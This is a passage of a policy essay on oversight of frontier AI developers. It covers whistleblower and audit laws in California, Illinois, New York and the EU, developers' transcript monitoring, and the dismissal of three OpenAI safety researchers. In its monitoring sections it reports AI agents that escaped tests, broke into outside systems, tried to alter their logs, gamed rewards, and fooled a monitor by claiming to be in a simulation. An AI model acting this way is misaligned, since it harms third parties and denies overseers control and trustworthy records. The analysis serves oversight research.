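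These deadlines are too long to help her, because the release is only two weeks away. The company could send its first update after the model is on sale, and the directors might not see her report for almost three months. The update also differs from the written answer on the third rung of the ladder, because the company only has to tell her how its investigation is going. The vice-president doesn't have to accept or reject her warning, or give reasons for releasing the model anyway.

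The law protects her better if the company punishes her. If she is dismissed, for example, she first has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask a court for a temporary order before the case is over. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten her colleagues into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. These orders deal with retaliation, so the judge cannot use them to delay the release.

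The state's fine for retaliation would not deter a company, though a damages claim might. LawAI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, which even the smallest company in the large category takes in every ten and a half minutes or so. The $1 million maximum in SB 53 applies to other violations, such as failing to report an incident or violating the framework.

A protected report can also reach an official who has no clear authority to act on it. According to LawAI, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports but has no clear power to make the companies change what they do. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and LawAI knew of no federal authority with established jurisdiction over these risks. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticised the whistleblower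 provisions but credited the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees their rights.

SB 53 does expand what staff can report. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An employee who sees that a public risk report is misleading can therefore report a violation of law to the state. LawAI considers this the first legal protection for employees who correct companies' statements about their safety frameworks, although employees can make these corrections only to the authorities.

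### A contractor who reports something lawful

Suppose a developer in California hires a contractor to attack its models and find their weaknesses. The contractor notices that the developer leaves AI agents running on its internal systems at weekends with nobody reading the alerts. No law forbids this, and the developer's framework does not mention it. The contractor writes to the attorney general, and the developer ends his contract.

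SB 53 does not protect the contractor, because it covers only employees. The state's general whistleblower law also covers only employees, and only when they report violations of law. These omissions are serious because, as LawAI notes, frontier companies often use contractors for this kind of testing. SB 53 does not protect firms that evaluate models either. The contractor could argue in court that he was really an employee, which might work if he had a long-term, full-time contract with one company. Even then, he would have to be a covered employee and have reasonable cause to believe that the unread alerts created a catastrophic risk.

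Illinois has copied most of California's AI whistleblower rules, including the definition of a covered employee, in a law that takes effect in January 2027. But its older Whistleblower Act is broader. It protects any employee, not just safety staff, who believes in good faith that a practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it sets no minimum number of victims. The contractor would still have to show that he counted as an employee.

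New York law would protect him better. According to LawAI, the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of substantial dangers that break no law, including a danger of significant harm to one person. Because the law wasn't written for AI, it applies regardless of how much computing power a developer used or how much money it makes. But many frontier developers are in California.

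The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers self-employed contractors and people who work for subcontractors. It also protects whistleblowers' relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive generally does not cover dangers that breach no EU rule. However, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. This general duty makes fewer dangerous practices lawful, and leaving AI agents unmonitored could itself be a breach.

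The Directive also gives people the right to go public if they have reported a breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach presents an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. This right comes closer than anything in SB 53 to the fourth principle of the 2024 letter. But companies and authorities generally have three months to tell a whistleblower what they have done, which is slower than California's monthly update.

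The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can submit reports in any official EU language and remain anonymous even when they answer follow-up questions. The Californian contractor could use it, but he probably could not get his contract back under European employment law.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger broke no law. Contractors would have this federal claim only if Congress passed the bill.

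### What companies promise in their own policies

Some companies offer protections that the law does not require. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Anthropic and Microsoft have promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage public warnings about safety. That went further than SB 53, which does not stop companies from restricting what staff tell the press.

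The legal force of these promises depends partly on where a company writes them down. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks a promise in its frontier AI framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and any employee can report the breach. The law doesn't give that backing to a promise that appears only in a staff handbook.

The same rule could turn other internal arrangements into legal duties. If a company's framework says it will not release a model without its safety board's consent, releasing one without that consent would violate state law. But the company can amend its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could remove the board's veto and release the model the same day, before publishing either. SB 53 therefore makes it harder for a company to withdraw a power in secret, but still allows the company to withdraw it.

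A large developer also has a reason to promise less, since vague commitments are harder to breach. "We will monitor all agents" creates a clear duty, but an employee or a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a developer had broken a promise to "apply appropriate monitoring."

### Illinois makes companies hire an auditor

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed the bill on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, large developers must each hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with their own frameworks and the state's disclosure rules.

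The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill is now called, entitles the auditor to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act gives the auditor no express right to interview staff. An auditor who worked only from documents could miss what the engineer knows about her monitoring tool but has not written down.

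The auditor's report must explain any material departure from the rules, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including how the company designates and empowers the senior people responsible for them. This is the closest any of the American laws comes to addressing influence inside a company. An auditor could report, for example, that the head of safety is responsible for a release but has no authority to delay it. The company would have to publish that finding unless it had grounds to redact it, but it would not have to give the head of safety that authority.

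The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It also sends the state a redacted copy, and the act allows redactions even when state officials ask to see the report. Nothing in the act entitles the auditor to publish separately or to dispute a redaction in public, and the company can impose confidentiality requirements. METR's voluntary agreement with Anthropic is better on both points, but it covers only one company, while the act will apply to every large developer.

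A bad audit does not stop a release. The attorney general can use it as evidence that a company broke its own framework and seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about two days. The act's one ban on developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois applies to large developers that have not filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee, so a bad audit does not trigger it. The statement lists details such as the company's addresses, owners and contact people.

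### California and New York leave audits optional

California took a different approach in two laws that its governor signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

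Neither creates a right to enter a company. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Auditors' access therefore depends on their contract with the company. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, whether the company was audited is relevant but does not settle the case.

Earlier drafts of the bill would have given auditors more influence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which private organisations would certify models and could withdraw certification from those that failed to meet their requirements. If a company were sued over a certified model, the court would have started by presuming that the company had taken reasonable care. A company whose model lost certification could have kept selling it, but without that legal protection. Legislators removed both the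 certification power and the presumption before the bill passed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It does not require annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. California's SB 53 doesn't either, though it requires companies to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties and to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

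### The European Commission can take a model off the market

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents. It lets the companies do this work themselves. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act, generally calls for independent outside evaluators to test the models too. The code makes exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

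The AI Office receives a report on each model with the results of this work, but the public may see only a summary. If the Commission needs more information, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which may lead to such an evaluation.

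The Commission can then require a company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, or 200 times the highest penalty in Illinois. A bad evaluation can therefore lead to a model being restricted or withdrawn in the EU, but the Commission makes that decision, and the experts who examine the model only advise it. The Commission's power also concerns models on the European market, so a training run in California is much harder to reach.

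| Law | Who audits or evaluates | What they may see | Who reads the result | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor hired by the company, every year from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The company; the state and public get a redacted version | No, but it can support a claim for a penalty |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Designated or registered auditors, if a company wants one | Whatever the contract allows | Whoever the contract names | No |
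| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody, unless the company chooses to | Whatever the company allows | The public sees what the company discloses | No |
| EU AI Act | The company, or experts appointed by the Commission | The Commission's experts can get the model and its source code | The AI Office | Yes, if the Commission decides to act |

### How high the statutes reach

The ladder of influence makes it easier to compare these laws with what companies already allow voluntarily. The table shows the highest rung that each law guarantees, at least in part, to staff or outside evaluators.

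| Law | Staff | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | To be heard by directors, plus part of a written answer | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as in California | To publish, but only through the company and with its redactions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | None beyond the state's general whistleblower law | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | To publish, in limited circumstances | To be heard by the Commission |

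No law in the table lets an engineer or an auditor delay a release. American staff get protection and an update on the company's investigation, and in Illinois the company must publish the auditors' report. In the United States, the decision to stop a release stays with the company's executives and directors. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general is only a partial exception, because the power it secures to halt a release belongs to directors.

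Putting these rights in law therefore deals well with the problem of withdrawal, but legislatures have so far secured only fairly modest rights. Some voluntary arrangements go further. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity after a serious security alert that they cannot dismiss, and no American statute in the table gives staff a comparable power. However, OpenAI could cancel that arrangement at any time, which it could not do with an engineer's legal right to go to the attorney general.

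Legislators could require companies to give staff or auditors the stronger powers, for instance by making an independent auditor's approval a condition of release. The objections to vetoes would apply more strongly to such a law. A company can change its rules within weeks if its safety board blocks too many sound releases, but a legislature might take years to correct the same mistake. This is a reason to start with rights that do less harm when used mistakenly, such as the right to report to the attorney general. A mistaken report wastes some officials' time but doesn't keep a product off the market, as a mistaken refusal of approval would.

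### Cost, leaks and a shortage of auditors

Companies have to pay for audits, and if states set different rules, companies could pay for much the same work more than once. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of the cost. It used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Staff time would be extra. But $400,000 is only 0.08% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that Illinois will require to have an audit, and smaller developers are exempt.

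The states have also tried to limit duplication. Illinois borrowed most of its definitions from California, and will let companies follow equivalent federal rules instead if those rules also require independent audits. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept audits that companies have already had for similar purposes, where practicable. The cost to the states may be harder to dismiss. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the auditor scheme.

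Companies also worry that an auditor will leak secrets, or that a public report will help an attacker. Illinois addressed this concern with rules on note-taking, on-site reading and redaction, and both Illinois and California exempt whistleblowers' reports from public records requests. These measures make leaks less likely, but they also weaken the audit. An auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to compare a claim made in March with a log from June, and readers can't check a finding if the company has redacted the evidence for it.

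A more damaging objection is that auditors will check compliance without judging whether a company manages its risks well. The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows a framework that the company itself wrote. Stelling and colleagues found most frameworks weak, so a company could pass its audit while managing its risks badly. It could even improve its chances of passing by promising less. On the other hand, a compliance audit would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which none of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators will examine. It would also catch a company that breaks a clear promise, as xAI did with Grok 4.

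The objection is stronger if audits replace deeper investigation than if they add to it. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published the required summary might have found nothing wrong with the February risk report that METR criticised.

There may also be too few people who can do the work. Illinois requires auditors to have employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety. Many of these experts work for the companies that need auditing, and the outside organisations are small. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were so few that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI.

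Supporters reply that people will train as auditors once the law requires companies to hire them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that California's laws were a first step towards further requirements. But California has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for a qualified auditor, and the Illinois audit requirement begins on the same day, so companies may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any.

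A legislature can withdraw a right too. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Levi and colleagues report that the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and would not replace any state protection that Congress removed. MLex reported that a bipartisan federal bill from July 2026 might bring audit requirements, but Congress had not passed it by September 10. Until Congress acts, an engineer's protection will depend on the state where she works. A future federal law could extend that protection to the whole country or remove it.

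## The argument that developers can find things out for themselves

Works councils, safety boards and whistleblower laws all depend on someone noticing a danger and deciding to report it. Developers are building a substitute by recording what their AI systems do and using other AI systems to search the records. A developer that can detect dangerous events this way relies less on people's willingness to report them, and so has less need to offer people influence in return for reporting.

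Stasavage's emperors also had less need of councils because their officials measured the harvest. In Aghion and Tirole's model, tools that help a developer investigate raise E, the probability that it finds things out for itself. The argument concerns only the practical sense of "must". Even if it is right, legal duties would remain, as would any claim bystanders have to a say.

One strong point in favour of this argument is that there is often nobody who could tell the developer about a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had known that the test machines were connected to the internet. Whistleblower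 protection would not have helped, because nobody had anything to report.

### How the tools work

Developers can monitor a model through its transcript, a log of what the model wrote, which tools it used and what those tools returned. The transcript usually includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A live monitor reads the transcript as the model produces it and can block an action, while an offline monitor reads it afterwards.

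Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a live monitor for test environments. If a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Offline monitors cover most other internal use of the company's most capable agents.

OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused more on employees who use models to write code than on research runs. It now wants to monitor every job in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. Findings like these could also go into the safety documentation that OpenAI wants for every frontier reinforcement learning run.

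Developers also measure themselves with surveys and indices. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Staff surveys are a poor substitute for informants because they also rely on asking people.

### What the searches have found

Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. AI agents searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By July 24, Anthropic had found the three intrusions, the earliest from April.

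The search missed a fourth incident, a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, when it was assembling transcripts to share with METR and noticed another set of runs with internet access. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that the wider search had found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

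Informants cannot review transcripts on this scale. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to get through 481 million, and 77 years for the 9.2 million.

Searches can also uncover causes. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. OpenAI concluded that giving agents tasks they couldn't solve honestly had contributed a lot to their overstepping their limits.

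Developers have found some problems early enough to act on them. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that a model was gaming its rewards and threw away three days of training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It published this account on July 20, the same day it concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

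Developers may also be able to automate some of what safety staff do. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working as an automated alignment researcher, had mitigated ten target failures in a study that used 28 human researchers for comparison. Anthropic acknowledged that these failures were narrower than those in real products. It rejected Claude's methods only when they damaged abilities on a fixed list, so an accepted method may have damaged others. It also hadn't tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and it noted that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure. Developers most need informants to notice failures that nobody has identified, which is a different skill from mitigating known ones.

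### Eight weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI had many of these tools before the Hugging Face attack, and some of them worked. The dates below come from its incident report.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using a software server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
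| July 5 | Another alert followed the server's failure, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control | OpenAI took the server offline, then resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | It announced that it had suffered a security incident |
| July 19–20 | A security tool raised an alert, and investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

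The last step was partly luck. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a United Nations scientific panel, attribute the delay to engineers not understanding what they had seen. OpenAI's dates suggest that information was also slow to reach leaders. Responders knew about the message board on June 27, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know eight days later that it existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered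 an earlier response.

OpenAI also says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI revised the monitor after learning what the attack looked like. Tools had also raised alerts on June 27 and July 5, so another alert would have helped only if people had responded to it differently.

### Four conditions for doing without informants

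An informant is useful if she saw what happened, recognised the danger, has no reason to play it down, and can reach someone able to act. A developer's own tools can replace her only if they do the same work. That gives four conditions:

- The event leaves a record.
- Someone knows what to look for in the record.
- A person without a stake in the answer checks the tool.
- The result reaches the decision-maker in time.

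Anthropic could discover in August what a model had done in January because it had kept the transcripts. Such records have also been fairly resistant to tampering by models. OpenAI found that agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, but none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of their actions changed what its monitors see.

Ordinary oversights are a bigger problem, because a tool can't detect anything in conversations it isn't run on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

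The record of a model's reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reported a "substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought can be monitored. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, which mostly meant that testers had told them to try. It found no sign that the models hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety restrictions. The results show a weakness in the method on which OpenAI is building its new monitoring, though they don't show that Astra conceals misbehaviour in normal use. Gizmodo noted that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that already called this kind of monitoring valuable but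 "fragile".

Transcripts also record only what models do, so if a vice-president dismisses a warning in conversation, a search of agents' logs won't find it. Monitoring AI systems therefore barely reduces a company's dependence on people to report who overruled whom.

A developer can have evidence of an incident without knowing to look for it. Anthropic had the April transcripts for three months before OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to search them for intrusions. The January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but mostly it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of test transcripts. US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

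Reading every transcript would not have been enough either. In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic later ran its offline monitor on that transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic says its newer live monitors reliably catch behaviour like this, but it built them after the incidents.

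Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and the first scan of the 481 million transcripts flagged about 1.3 million for every run that was part of an incident. Only an AI system could review that many, and Anthropic used Claude to review Claude. It also used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26% figure for AI-led research. These models may be good judges, but if they share a blind spot with the systems they are judging, people who rely on them won't see it.

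People inside the company make mistakes of this kind too. Anthropic's monitors flagged some training environments as flawed, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer. The scale of the work probably contributed, since by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. When it froze changes for about a month, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

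Anthropic also judged its models less harshly in its first account of the intrusions than in its second. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, after testing how the models behaved when researchers changed the evidence they were given, it withdrew that judgement and described biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but it knew that METR was going to examine the same transcripts, and it had found the fourth intrusion only because it was preparing for METR.

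OpenAI's account of its missed warnings has had less scrutiny. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That request did not cover what OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June or what they did about it.

Information has to reach decision-makers in time for them to act on it. Anthropic learned of the January intrusion about six months after it had released Opus 4.6. An employee who had seen it happen could have raised it before the release. At OpenAI, the people on call had the information two weeks before the break-in, but it went no further.

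OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing an alert is a sensible response to such delays. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Neither measure helps much with slower decisions, where evidence can arrive in time without settling what to do.

Anthropic faced such a decision with Mythos 5. It trained two versions, one of them with tasks meant to teach the model to accept failure rather than get around a legitimate obstacle. The version without those tasks tested as slightly less aligned, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. Better measurement might have made the warning clearer, but someone would still have had to decide how much usability to give up for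 a small and uncertain gain in safety, and staff whose job is to look for danger might have decided differently.

### The people who read the instruments

When the four conditions hold, a developer depends less on the employee who happens to see an agent misbehave and more on the people who build the tools and read their output. These people choose which runs to record, set how suspicious an action must look to trigger an alert, and judge whether the alert is false. Executives are unlikely to have the time or skill to do this themselves.

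The engineer in the invented case is one of these people. She knows that the monitoring tool doesn't check the work of second copies. A developer can't learn this from the tool, because its list of alerts is empty whether the second copies behave well or badly. A developer needs her discovery only if it uses the tool, and needs it most if it relies on nothing else.

In the earlier calculations from Aghion and Tirole's model, a developer with E at 0.9 could let its staff almost stop searching without losing much. That holds if E doesn't depend on those staff. If they maintain the tools that keep E at 0.9, E will fall as they lose interest, and the developer may not notice until something goes wrong.

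Developers could try to automate this work too. OpenAI is already using its own models to test the security of its research systems, and Anthropic's automated researchers are a step in the same direction. Developers would then depend on those models and would need some way to know they were reliable. The Mythos 5 transcript shows the risk, because one model's mistaken reasoning misled another model that was supposed to be checking it.

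Monitoring also requires money and computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a substantial safety overhead at OpenAI. Managers under pressure will be tempted to monitor less, and the people who run the monitoring tools will be the first to know what the company can no longer detect.

None of this entitles monitoring staff to a veto over releases, and they may monitor well without any power over what happens next. But an alert is of little use unless the person who receives it is allowed to act on it. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by changing what staff may do as well as improving its tools. Staff who receive the most serious alerts can now end the experiment concerned, and the company has promised to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart.

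## Do warnings work when the people giving them have no power?

OpenAI lets the staff who receive its most serious alerts end an experiment, but most people who notice a danger inside an AI company can only report it. If reporting is enough, a developer can learn about dangers without giving these people a say in its decisions. Whether it is enough depends on whether people who know of a danger speak up, and whether executives change their plans when they do.

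The greater the risk of dismissal, the more likely a warning must be to work before it is worth giving. Suppose the engineer in the invented case would lose $2 million in pay and shares if the company dismissed her, and that preventing a faulty release is worth $1 million to her. If she thinks reporting the gap carries a 1% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $20,000, so reporting is worthwhile if it has at least a 2% chance of changing the decision. If she puts the risk at 5%, she needs at least a 10% chance. Few people do this sum, and some will report out of duty whatever the odds. But it shows why a company that punishes few people may still hear few warnings if its staff also think that warnings are useless.

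### Three dismissals at OpenAI

News broke around October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who contrasted the dismissals with Sam Altman's public support for slowing AI development.

All three were prominent in safety work. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni had also worked on. Korbak and Balesni were also lead authors on the influential 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning, according to a post quoted by thezvi. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, according to the letter the three later published.

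OpenAI has not published the reasons it gave each of them. The table gives their own accounts, as reported by KJZZ and Financial Express.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
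| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once |

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni said on X that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

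On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety bodies. It asked the company to embed outside evaluators as promised, preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They wrote that OpenAI had been making up its procedures as the Hugging Face investigation went along, and that Korbak believed he was following them. They said Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said they had discussed their outside contacts with directors and top executives. They denied being the source of a press story about new OpenAI models that are harder to monitor.

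OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader had already told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

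Some of the evidence favours the researchers. OpenAI dismissed three well-known internal critics at about the same time, and at least one says he was dismissed for doing work the company had assigned him. Other evidence favours OpenAI. All three had voiced alarm in public without losing their jobs over it, and Korbak had written that he was happy OpenAI let him say how unhappy he was with it. OpenAI's first statement referred to "accessing" sensitive information as well as handling it, which fits Wang's account of the inbox.

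Both accounts could be partly true. A company might apply a real rule strictly to people it finds troublesome and leniently to everyone else. To test this, an outsider would need to know what information the three had shared or seen, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same. OpenAI has released neither, and it has not described the wider breach of trust. thezvi points out that OpenAI also did not claim to have told the researchers what that breach was. An employer can have good legal reasons to keep such things private, but without them outsiders cannot settle the dispute over motive.

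### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

The dismissals could silence other employees even if they were justified. Colleagues know that three people who criticised OpenAI and dealt with outside evaluators were dismissed, but they don't know exactly what those people did wrong. An employee who fears dismissal will therefore avoid everything the three were known for, including things that OpenAI wants its staff to do. If the company had named the offence, colleagues could have avoided only that. Wang wrote publicly that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

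Conversely, proof that OpenAI retaliated would not show that its other researchers kept quiet. They might have thought they were too valuable to fire, or cared too much about the danger to stay silent.

There is little evidence so far about the effect. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but the three had left by then and were in a dispute with the company. thezvi also expects less open speech, and noted that nobody at OpenAI had commented on the affair. Employees may have kept quiet because they were afraid, because lawyers had told them to, or because they knew no more than anyone else. In November, more than two dozen people still discussed safety worries at OpenAI and Anthropic with Mills, all anonymously. That would fit a shift from open to anonymous criticism, but six of the OpenAI signatories of the 2024 letter had already withheld their names.

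Some OpenAI employees thought criticism was risky before October 2026. A year earlier, an employee of Encode, a three-person policy nonprofit, had accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Fortune (2025) reported that Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in response that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, says the company dismissed him in 2024 on a pretext after he took security concerns to its directors. Any attempt to measure the effect of the latest dismissals has to account for this existing fear.

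OpenAI's directors can judge better than outsiders because, under SB 53, they receive quarterly reports from the company's anonymous channel and can compare the last quarter of 2026 with earlier ones. A fall in the total number of concerns would be hard to interpret, because staff might be frightened or might have found fewer problems. A jump in the share of concerns raised anonymously would be more worrying.

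The letter's effect on OpenAI is just as hard to isolate. In November the company included METR in its embedded assessments, so it did not use the dismissals to break with METR, as Korbak had feared it would. But Altman had promised such assessments in September, before the letter. OpenAI also set clearer rules for contact between its staff and the new evaluators, but it did so mostly by limiting which employees the evaluators may talk to, while the three had wanted open dialogue.

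### What California alleges about OpenAI's culture

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety, and that this culture made the attack predictable. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models.

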